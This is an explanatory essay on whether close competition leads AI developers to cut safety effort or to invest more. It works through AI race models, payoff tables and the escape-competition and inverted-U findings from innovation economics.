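# Does close competition make AI developers cut safety corners or invest more?

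## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that develop advanced AI compete to release more capable systems, and each decides how much money, staff and time to put into keeping its systems from doing harm. Economists and AI governance researchers disagree about how competition affects that effort. Some predict a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its safety effort in response to the others until all of them are less safe than they would jointly choose. Others draw on research into innovation in other industries, where close rivals sometimes invest more than firms that face little competition. The two predictions often concern different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

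Two developers are neck-and-neck when they are at almost the same technological level. Suppose each has a new system ready and can release it now or spend another month testing it. Testing may reveal a fault in time to repair it, but it also gives the rival a month to release first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents an economic model of a similar choice. Two firms decide whether to deploy in the first of two periods or to run tests and wait for the second. An early firm wins a larger market share than a late one, but if its technology turns out to be unsafe, society suffers a large harm and the firm pays for only part of it.

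In this model, competition can drive both firms to release early even though their combined profit would be higher if both waited. The opposite failure also occurs. When tests are imprecise and the two technologies are very similar, a firm may hold back so that its rival takes the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe. So even with two firms and one decision, competition can either speed up or delay release.

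### Two budgets, and the danger they are set against

Capability investment is the money, compute and staff that a developer spends on improving its product or releasing it sooner ("compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems run on). Safety effort is the money, compute, staff and time it spends on making the product less likely to do harm. Suppose a developer has 900 people working on capability and 100 on safety when a rival catches up. If it expands the capability team to 1,500, partly by moving 20 people out of safety, it invests more and cuts corners at the same time. If it instead expands capability to 1,500 and safety to 130, both kinds of spending grow. Total research spending rises in either case, so that figure alone can't show whether safety effort fell. The escape-competition effect, in which closely matched rivals innovate more because they earn little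 profit while level, is a claim about capability investment and doesn't predict whether safety effort will rise or fall.

How much capability and safety research compete for resources depends on whether the total budget can grow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a fixed amount of compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so more capability research leaves less for customers or safety. A developer that can raise new money is less constrained. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, extra resources for each firm always make artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks) arrive sooner. They can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how many firms are racing.

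A larger safety budget is still no guarantee of a safer product, because the product may have become more dangerous in the meantime. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put this into two formulas. Write *x* for the compute a developer spends on safety and *y* for the compute it spends on performance:

performance *p* = B · *y*^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A · *x*^α · *p*^(−θ)

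A and B are constants, and α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. If the developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). With α and β at one half and θ at 2, doubling both budgets multiplies the odds by about 0.71. A developer that began with odds of nine to one, a 10 percent chance of disaster, ends with a chance of nearly 14 percent, even though it spent twice as much on safety. To keep the risk at 10 percent while doubling its performance compute, it would have had to quadruple its safety compute. If θ is only 0.5, doubling both budgets improves the odds by 19 percent. Nobody knows the true value of θ, which helps determine whether increasing both budgets makes disaster more or less likely.

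*Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws on a toy model by Carlsmith with two quantities. The capability frontier is the most capable system a developer has built or deployed so far, and the safety range is the level of capability it can handle safely. In the model, development is safe as long as the safety range is above the frontier. A race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so the frontier can overtake a developer's safety range even if that range is growing faster than ever.

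Gan's model gives a rough sense of how much the extra month of testing matters. In the model, a year of safety research at a constant 5 percent of compute cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. One month therefore cuts the hazard still ahead by about 8 percent, though it also adds a month of exposure to the system the developer already has. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario, not to estimate any real company's risk. They still show that a developer can cut corners just by moving faster, even if it doesn't change its safety budget.

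The exponent θ represents the safety-performance tradeoff, in which more safety effort makes a developer slower or its product weaker. For example, capping a self-driving car's speed makes it safer but slower. The tradeoff does not always hold. As Jensen and colleagues point out, few people would buy a self-driving car unless it drove both well and safely, and in such a market θ could be close to zero or even negative.

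Where the tradeoff does hold, better safety methods may reduce risk less than expected. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a breakthrough that lets every company make its systems safer at little cost. Each company can keep its performance the same and accept the lower risk, or use the gain to build a more powerful and riskier system. Competition favours the riskier choice, and in the model this can cancel the whole safety benefit. The exception is a company already pushing performance as far as it will go, which keeps the extra safety because it can't trade it for more performance.

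### What "close competition" can mean

"Close competition" can refer to at least three conditions: many rivals, a small lead, and a large reward for a small advantage. These don't have to occur together. Two firms can be evenly matched in a market that no third firm can enter, and twenty firms can all be years behind a leader. Two evenly matched firms may also sell such different products that a slight improvement in one wins hardly any of the other's customers.

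The number of rivals is the easiest of these to put into a model. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of the working paper by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, reports that as more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. As Dziuda puts it, "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes". The finding is about adding a company, though a reader could easily take "competition" in the headline to mean two companies that have drawn level.

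The lead is how far the front developer is ahead of the next in capability or time, and studying its effect takes a different kind of study. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race against an opponent, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Because the experiment varied position in the race, its result doesn't show whether five developers are more dangerous than two. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) separates three influences in a model of two states: their relative technical knowledge, the severity of the safety-performance tradeoff, and enmity, which is how much a competitor loses if its rival succeeds safely and it does not.

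The reward for a slim lead depends on the rules of the contest. Jensen and colleagues set a developer's chance of winning equal to its share of total performance, so a developer with 51 points against 49 wins 51 percent of the time. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises and in which a smaller lead means less safety, the highest score wins, so 51 beats 49 every time. Researchers call the degree to which a performance lead determines the winner decisiveness, and real AI markets could lie anywhere between these two rules. Choi and colleagues give reasons to expect a large reward for being early: data from users improves the product, a better model speeds up research on its successor, and customers find it costly to switch. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that AI knowledge leaks quickly to competitors and that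 AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover stay dominant. If that is right, two developers can be level without either having much to gain from a month's head start.

Economists who study ordinary investment have found that competition can raise or lower it, depending on how competition is measured. "More competition" can mean more firms or products that are closer substitutes. Vives (2008), in *Innovation and Competitive Pressure*, showed that the first tends to reduce what each firm spends on lowering its costs, whereas the second tends to increase it. Schmutzler (2013), in *Competition and investment*, found that the effect also depends on a firm's position, with tougher competition more likely to raise investment by a firm whose costs are already low.

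Research on safety can mislead in the same way. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled firms that build products on a single supplier's language model, and found that competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise the industry's profit. This gives limited support to the view that rivalry makes AI safer, because in the same model adding firms lowers what each of them spends. Tsoy also assumes that safety work never makes the model less useful and that the firms themselves pay for accidents, and leaves catastrophes out of the analysis. The model therefore excludes the main causes of a race to the bottom, which are the tradeoff between safety and usefulness and the harm to people outside the firms.

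### Why both may release when both would rather wait

To predict what rivals will do, most of these models look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no rival could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for anyone. We can return to the two level developers and assign invented payoffs to their choices, listing the first developer's payoff first.

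| | Rival tests | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Developer releases** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the rival tests, the developer earns 7 by releasing and 5 by testing. If the rival releases, the developer earns 3 by releasing and nothing by testing. The developer earns more by releasing in both cases, and so does its rival, so both release. Each earns 3, though each would have earned 5 if both had tested.

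Now suppose that buyers, courts or regulators reduce a developer's payoff by 4 whenever it releases without testing. Releasing alone is then worth 3 and releasing together is worth −1, so both developers test, even though the rivalry is as close as before. If the reduction is 2.5, the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. A developer does better by testing if it thinks the chance that its rival will test is above one half, and by releasing if it thinks the chance is lower. Choi and colleagues find a similar situation in their model and call the bad outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

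Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, used a table of this kind in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) to identify what helps AI companies cooperate on safety. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other to reciprocate, gain more if all cooperate, lose less if they alone cooperate, gain less by not cooperating when others do, and lose more if no one cooperates. When the lead is small, a developer gains more by not cooperating, because that could decide who is in front. Its rival has the same incentive, so each has less reason to trust the other. This argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may not exist. Late entrants can copy the front-runner's research and learn from its mistakes.

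Competition that firms cannot escape sometimes benefits the public, as a price war benefits customers. Competition that makes AI less safe is different because it can cause shared harm, which is damage that falls on rivals and outsiders as well as on the developer that caused it. Shared harm weakens the incentive to be careful in two ways. First, a developer that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its speed but counts only part of the danger. In Gan's model, a lab in a race of three counts one third of the hazard it adds. Second, caution protects a developer less, because a rival's disaster can still harm it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because dropping out would give up the chance of winning without sparing them the catastrophe.

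### The ordinary reasons to pay for safety

In most industries, companies have financial reasons to care about safety, so nobody has to appeal to their kindness. Askell and colleagues describe the pressures that create those reasons and ask how well each would work on AI companies.

The first incentive to invest in safety comes from buyers. If they know how safe a product is and prefer a safe one, they will pay more for it or refuse a dangerous alternative. This incentive is weak when buyers can't judge safety. Hardly any passenger can judge the software that helps fly an aircraft, and a complex AI model is no easier to inspect. Buyers can wait to see which products fail, but that works poorly if the first failure is catastrophic. The developer may not know how safe its system is either, and a company that is wrongly confident will underinvest in safety however much its customers care.

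Reputation extends the pressure over time, because a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years could lose their goodwill by releasing a bad product. This effect weakens when no one can trace the damage to a particular company, as with a gradual loss of trust in what people read online. Reputation may also matter little if a single advance would put a developer so far ahead that it no longer needed its customers' goodwill.

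Liability law can protect some people whom market pressure does not. When Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles in 2018 for a possible brake fault, the fault could also have endangered pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. A court can make a manufacturer pay for such injuries, but it cannot collect more than the company and its insurers have, so the company has too little incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. People not yet born also cannot bring a claim. Askell and colleagues also noted that the law had not settled who should be liable for harm caused by an autonomous system.

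Regulation can fill some of these gaps by requiring safety work before anyone is hurt. Medicines are the usual comparison. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure together have raised the minimum standard to a level most people accept. AI is harder to regulate in this way because regulators struggle to measure how dangerous a system is, the technology can change faster than the rules, and a company that dislikes one country's law can move to another.

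Few AI-specific rules existed when Askell and colleagues wrote. The European Union has since adopted its AI Act, which Choi and colleagues cite as an example of direct, risk-based regulation. In the United States, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord provides for safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, it carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop. Such audits could raise safety effort, but each developer would still have as much to gain from speed as before.

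## A model in which a smaller lead means less safety

Much of the theory of AI races builds on a short model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. A team can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions, and the model predicts how many it will take.

Each team starts with a capability *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities lie between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with a capability of 1.3 that takes every precaution scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.8 that chooses a safety level of 0.4 and scores 0.4.

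The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, a disaster hits every team equally. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity therefore ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Enmity here depends on how much a competitor would lose if a rival won, so it can be high without hatred. Two companies on good terms could have high enmity if the winner would put the loser out of business. Enmity could be low even between bitter rivals if the product they are competing over matters little to either of them.

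### How the lead sets the leader's safety

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but every precaution lowers its score. If it chooses a safety of *s*, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety just below *s* − Δ. The laggard then wins the race, and its expected payoff is about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*) · *s*. Overtaking therefore pays when

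*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) · *s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

In equilibrium, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety above Δ/*e* would tempt the laggard to overtake.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the laggard could win with a safety just under 0.3, which would give it nearly a 30 percent chance of success where it would otherwise get nothing. If the leader's safety is 0.2, the laggard can overtake it only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain, so it has no reason to try. A lead of 0.5 lets the leader be more careful, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent.

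Lower enmity has a similar effect. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard gets half the value of winning when the leader succeeds, so it has something to lose by causing a disaster. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can then keep a safety of 0.4, for a 60 percent chance of disaster, and one that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe. But when there is no lead, safety falls to zero at any enmity above zero, which is the most extreme version of the claim that close competition makes developers cut corners.

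Teams can lower enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends the model by having every team promise to give part of any enormous profit to good causes. If each team values those causes as highly as its own success, a promise to give away half the prize cuts an enmity of 1 to 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, that lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent. But the winner has to keep the promise after the race, when it may be powerful enough to break it.

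The units make these numbers hard to apply to real companies. A lead of 0.2 means a fifth of the progress a team could gain by abandoning all its precautions. A three-month lead could be large if safety work delays a release by four months, but small if the delay is three years.

### What the teams know about each other

In these examples, the leader cuts its safety because it knows how close its rival is. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, so that dropping every precaution gains a team half as much as the largest possible gap in capability.

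In one case, nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. This can happen because an organisation may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is or which approach will work. If a team lowers its safety by 0.01 from complete safety, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, or 0.005. It also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal, so neither team cuts safety and the risk is zero. For *n* teams, the formula is *s* = μ/(*e* · *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

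If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risk than strong ones. Each team's safety is *s* = *c*/(*e* · (*n* − 1) + 1), again capped at 1, so in the example it is half the team's capability. The stronger team wins, and the higher of two capabilities drawn between 0 and 2 averages 4/3. The winner's safety therefore averages 2/3, and a third of races end in disaster.

When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its safety if its lead is below 1, which happens in three quarters of races. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 5/12, or about 42 percent. The same formulas give much higher risks for five teams.

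| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk partly because it shrinks the lead. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), or 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. Even when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it expects to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness less often.

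The exception is that adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. With a μ of 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. This is a weak argument for more competitors, because the effect appears only where the risk is already low. At the same enmity with a μ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent.

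Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information is dangerous and called this an information hazard, a harm that comes from spreading true knowledge. Their formulas only partly support this conclusion. Keeping every team ignorant of all capabilities is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk is 42 percent when capabilities are public and 56 percent when they are private. Armstrong and colleagues suggested more sharing where enmity and μ are low and more secrecy elsewhere, but noted that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

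### When a small advantage does not settle the race

The prediction that evenly matched rivals drop every precaution depends on the strong assumption that the highest score always wins. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum essay, calls this a cliff. A team just behind its rival can turn certain defeat into certain victory with a tiny cut in safety. The cut adds only a tiny risk, so it is always worth making.

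Without the cliff, a small cut to safety raises the chance of winning only slightly. The essay derives a rule for when such a cut is worthwhile: a developer should move resources from safety to capability only if the proportional fall in its chance of being safe, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than the share of value it expects to lose if its rival wins.

Suppose moving some staff off safety work would lower a developer's chance of being safe by 5 percent of its current value and raise its chance of winning by 10 percent. The ratio of the two changes is 0.5, so the move is worthwhile only if the expected loss from a rival's win is above about 0.5. Against an equally careful rival, that loss equals enmity. A more reckless rival makes it larger. With an enmity of 0.4 and a rival half as likely to be safe as the developer, the loss rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and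 the developer should move the staff.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built this uncertainty into the 2013 model for a race between two states. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* · *d*)),

where *m* is decisiveness. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6, and 98 percent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the rule becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues used.

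This changes what happens to rivals who know they are exactly level. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, and each extra win is worth *e* · *s* to it. The cut also costs it ε in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = 2/(*m* · *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 1, evenly matched rivals are completely safe when decisiveness is 2 or less. Their safety is 50 percent at a decisiveness of 4 and 20 percent at a decisiveness of 10. So being evenly matched causes a race to the bottom only if the rivals also care a lot about who wins and expect a small advantage to decide it.

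More decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model. When states know only their own capability, or nobody's, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is already zero. When capabilities are public, Emery-Xu and colleagues proved only that risk is higher when decisiveness is extreme than when it is near zero. In their simulations, risk climbs steeply and then falls slightly once *m* passes 20.

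### Whether information calms rivals or alarms them

Revealing capabilities can lower or raise risk. If states learn that they are far apart, they have less reason to compete, because cutting safety is unlikely to change who wins. If they learn that they are close, they may cut safety sharply to gain a small edge. Keeping capabilities secret is also dangerous, because a weak state may take risks to overtake a rival that is in fact no stronger.

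Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, private information is more dangerous than public information when *m* is below 6 and less dangerous when it is above 6. As decisiveness falls, states that know they are close quickly restore their precautions, because cutting them no longer improves their chance of winning much. A weak state that doesn't know how close its rival is restores them more slowly.

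This partly corrects the 2013 claim about information. Publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when the race is highly decisive. The other half of the claim still holds, because it is never riskier for states to know nothing about any capabilities than for each to know its own. That half has less practical use, since developers usually have some idea of what they can do and can't choose to forget it. They and governments have to decide whether to reveal what they know.

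A wide gap doesn't make every race safer either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard stays cautious when behind if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A capable and hostile laggard might still take safety risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and when it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. The United States revived its delayed satellite project and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa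 built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals.

These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because they mostly show how fast states built things and little about how much safety effort they gave up. The missile case supports the point about secrecy by showing that a state can race because it wrongly believes it is behind, but it doesn't show how a state that really is behind would act.

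The development of the first atomic bomb is an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government could forecast how long the work would take. It greatly increased spending and later went ahead with the first test, even though some physicists still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable. But rivalry can't explain all of this risk-taking, because the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the race.

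Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue in *Information in risky technology races*, a shorter account of their work, that AI companies' conduct also counts against the 2013 prediction. Leading labs regularly published their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety research. Uncertainty about how the technology would develop could explain this, because no lab could expect to win the race by cutting safety slightly. But customers, reputation and the threat of regulation could also explain it, so this doesn't show that decisiveness was low.

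Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser also tests its system, each state's caution protects it less, so both take fewer precautions. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and enmity is 1, dividing responsibility for safety equally between them can halve the precautions each takes.

### Repeated moves, buyers and regulators

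In both models each side chooses its level of safety only once, but real developers can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Each may hold back because it expects its rival to start racing if it doesn't. This works less well when firms hide new capabilities until release, because one can race for months before the other finds out. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that hides its progress for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Openness about internal systems therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, a benefit that models with a single choice leave out. Restraint still fails in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the firms consider the risk of disaster low.

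The 2013 model also assumes that safety only lowers a developer's score. Buyers who value safe products would offset some of that loss. Suppose they offset half of it, so that complete safety lowers the score by 0.5 points instead of 1. The leader's safety then doubles to 2Δ/*e*, and with an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety of 40 percent. Exactly level rivals become no safer under the 2013 rule, because even the smallest cut in safety still wins the race. If decisiveness is only 10, the same change raises their safety from 20 to 40 percent. So buyers can make level rivals safer even if they offset only part of the loss, as long as a tiny advantage doesn't decide the race.

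A regulator could make evenly matched developers safer even under the 2013 rule. If it required a safety level of at least 0.7 and could check that both developers complied, they would stop at 0.7 instead of falling to zero. A developer with a lead of 0.2 could choose almost 0.9, because its rival could not go below 0.7 to overtake it. The chance of disaster in that case would fall from 80 percent to about 10 percent.

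Such a rule would need ways of measuring safety that AI regulators still lack. Jensen and colleagues point out that countries may also regulate too little to outcompete each other, which moves the same problem from companies to governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence that these work over the long term.

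Another assumption may make the model overstate the danger. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than the worst kind of defeat, so at an enmity of 1 the laggard is no worse off after a disaster than after losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit in a model of two states. Each state either races or pauses and develops safely, and if a racing state wins, the risk of disaster is 15 percent. A safe victory is worth 1 and, when the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. The loss from a disaster, *C*, can be any size.

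In the model's setting with the least uncertainty, two evenly matched states both race if *C* is below about 1.6. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each does better by pausing whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty about who will win lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Even evenly matched rivals may therefore hold back if they fear disaster enough, though this depends on how large their leaders believe the danger is rather than on its actual size.

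None of these changes lets a developer respond to a close rival by becoming more capable. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side starts with a fixed capability and can gain ground only by giving up safety, not by raising more money, hiring more researchers or finding a better method. The models can therefore show when close rivals cut corners, but not whether they also invest more.

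## Why close rivals invest more: the escape-competition effect

Economists who study innovation usually assume that a firm can gain on its rival by paying for more research, which the race models rule out. In their models of step-by-step innovation, firms advance one technological level at a time. These models give the main theoretical reason to expect evenly matched rivals to invest more.

If two equally advanced firms each earn $100 million a year, and one could earn $200 million by pulling ahead, innovating is worth an extra $100 million a year. If a price war then cuts their current profits to zero but pulling ahead would still bring in $200 million, innovating is worth twice as much, even though both firms are poorer. The incentive to innovate is the profit after innovating minus the profit before, and the price war lowered only the profit before.

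*Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) traces this reasoning to Kenneth Arrow. In 1962 he argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitive firm does, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace profits it already had. But Joseph Schumpeter had warned in 1943 that if rivals quickly compete away the profit from an invention, nobody has a reason to pay for the research. Step-by-step models combine the two arguments by applying them to firms in different positions.

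### Level firms and laggards

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) sets out a simple version with two firms, which are either level or one step apart. The gap never exceeds one step because whenever the leader advances, the laggard automatically learns the leader's previous technology. A leader therefore gains nothing from further research and does none. If the firms are level, one that innovates takes the lead, and a laggard that innovates catches up.

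A leader earns π₁. A laggard's profit, π₋₁, is zero because the leader's prices drive it out of the market. Level firms each earn π₀ = (1 − Δ) · π₁, where Δ is the toughness of competition. At a Δ of 0.5 they collude and split the leader's profit, and at a Δ of 1 they undercut each other until neither earns anything. So Δ measures how far a level firm's profit falls below a leader's, not how close the firms are.

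Each firm chooses a research intensity *z*, the rate at which it innovates, at a cost of *z*²/2. Doubling the rate costs four times as much. Two other quantities matter: ρ is the firm's impatience, or how heavily it discounts future profit, and *h* is the rate at which a laggard catches up for free by copying. Each firm adds research until a little more would cost as much as it is worth to move up a step. That rule gives one equation for a level firm's research, *z*₀, and one for a laggard's, *z*₋₁:

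*z*₀²/2 + (ρ + *h*) · *z*₀ = π₁ − π₀

*z*₋₁²/2 + (ρ + *h* + *z*₀) · *z*₋₁ = (π₀ − π₋₁) + *z*₀²/2

The right side of the level firm's equation is its profit after innovating minus its profit before. Impatience and copying both reduce its research, because an impatient firm cares less about future profit and copying shortens a lead. The laggard's equation has the same form, with two additions. A laggard that draws level may later pull ahead, which adds *z*₀²/2 to the right side, but its rival may also pull ahead again, so *z*₀ appears on the left too.

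Suppose ρ + *h* is 0.3, the leader's profit is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0. When level firms collude, pulling ahead adds 0.1 to profit, and each level firm chooses a research intensity of 0.24. Under full competition, pulling ahead adds 0.2, and the intensity rises to 0.40. This rise is the escape-competition effect. Research costs rise with the square of intensity, so each firm's research spending nearly triples, from 0.028 to 0.08.

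The laggard instead cuts its research intensity from 0.20 to 0.11. Under full competition it earns nothing by drawing level, so its only reason to catch up is the chance of leading later. This drop in research is the Schumpeterian effect, and it is larger for impatient firms. If ρ were higher by 0.7, the same change in competition would cut the laggard's research by 85 percent instead of 47 percent.

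In the example, only the lagging firm does research until it catches up, and then both firms do. Their combined research intensity rises from 0.20 to 0.48 under collusion and from 0.11 to 0.80 under full competition. The increase is much larger under full competition, where level firms earn little. Part of each increase comes from the assumption that leaders do no research, which is unrealistic for most industries.

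### The inverted U in British industry

Tougher competition makes level firms do more research and laggards do less, so its effect on a whole industry depends on how often firms are level. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, worked this out for a very similar model. Splitting the 0.3 in the example into an impatience of 0.1 and a copying rate of 0.2 gives these results:

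| Competition (Δ) | Level firm's research | Laggard's research | Share of time the firms are level | Steps forward per period, both firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 46% | 0.436 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 35% | 0.452 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 28% | 0.443 |

In this example, innovation rises slightly and then falls slightly as competition gets tougher, a pattern economists call an inverted U. When competition is mild, firms are equally advanced much of the time, so a bit more competition mostly affects firms that want to escape it by innovating. When competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to catch up, so one firm is behind most of the time. With other numbers, innovation can keep rising or keep falling as competition increases.

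To test the prediction, Aghion and colleagues studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin in the industry, so a value of 0.95 means a margin of 5 percent. Patenting rose with competition up to a value of about 0.95, which was close to the median, and fell at higher values.

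This correlation could also arise because innovation affects competition, since a firm with a good invention may drive out its rivals. The 2005 study therefore used government decisions that changed competition for reasons with little obvious link to innovation. These were the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market, and orders by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, then the competition regulator. They reached different industries in different years, such as steel in 1987 and razors and blades in 1990. The curve hardly changed when the researchers used these decisions to isolate the effect of competition.

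Aghion and colleagues also used the same data to measure how far the firms in each industry were behind the most productive one. Industries with smaller gaps produced more patents at every level of competition, and their inverted U was steeper. Gaps were wider where competition was tougher, as the model predicts. But patents are a result of research and only an indirect measure of what firms spent. When the researchers used research spending instead, they again found an inverted U, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

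The finding has attracted a lot of scrutiny, and more since two of its authors won the Nobel prize. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, reanalysed the data with a statistical model that didn't force the curve to bend downwards. He put the probability of a rise followed by a fall above 99 percent. But both his model and the original assume that the curve has the same shape in every industry, and he found that the result depends on this assumption. His reanalysis also did not address his concern about whether patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition.

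Evidence from other countries is mixed. Griffith and Van Reenen list supporting studies from France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and South Africa. Hashmi found a negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data, and suggested that American industries may be less neck-and-neck than British ones. Beneito and colleagues found a positive relationship in Spain, and explained it with a model in which laggards innovate to avoid bankruptcy. The simple model leaves out this motive because its laggards can stay in business indefinitely while earning nothing.

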